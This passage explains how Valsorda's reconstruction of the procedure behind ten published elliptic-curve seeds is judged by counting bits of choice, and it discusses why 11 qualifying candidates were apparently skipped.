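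A successful explanation can be far more conclusive than any number of failed searches. Valsorda estimates that choosing any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, allows barely 30 bits of choice, or about a billion options. The probability that one of them would match an unrelated 160-bit number is about 1 in 10³⁹, and the procedure reproduces ten published seeds. In surprise accounting, listing the ten seeds takes 1,600 bits, while specifying them by their starting times and the positions of the successful attempts takes fewer than 300 bits, plus a short program.

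The discovery also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda describes a hypothetical attack that would have needed 70 bits of choice, far more than the clock allowed.

Valsorda lists 21 candidates that met all the known requirements, but only 10 became published seeds, and nobody knows why the program skipped the other 11. Valsorda suggests that the program may have had a bug that gave the wrong result about half the time, or that checking the candidates used up some of the generator's output, but neither explanation fits well.

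The skipped candidates might follow a rule, but with only 21 decisions, finding a rule that fits would not be enough to show that they do. There are about two million ways to accept or skip 21 candidates, so anyone who tried two million unrelated rules should expect one to fit by luck. A rule would be more convincing if it were very simple, or if it also predicted which candidates the program skipped for curves not used to find it.
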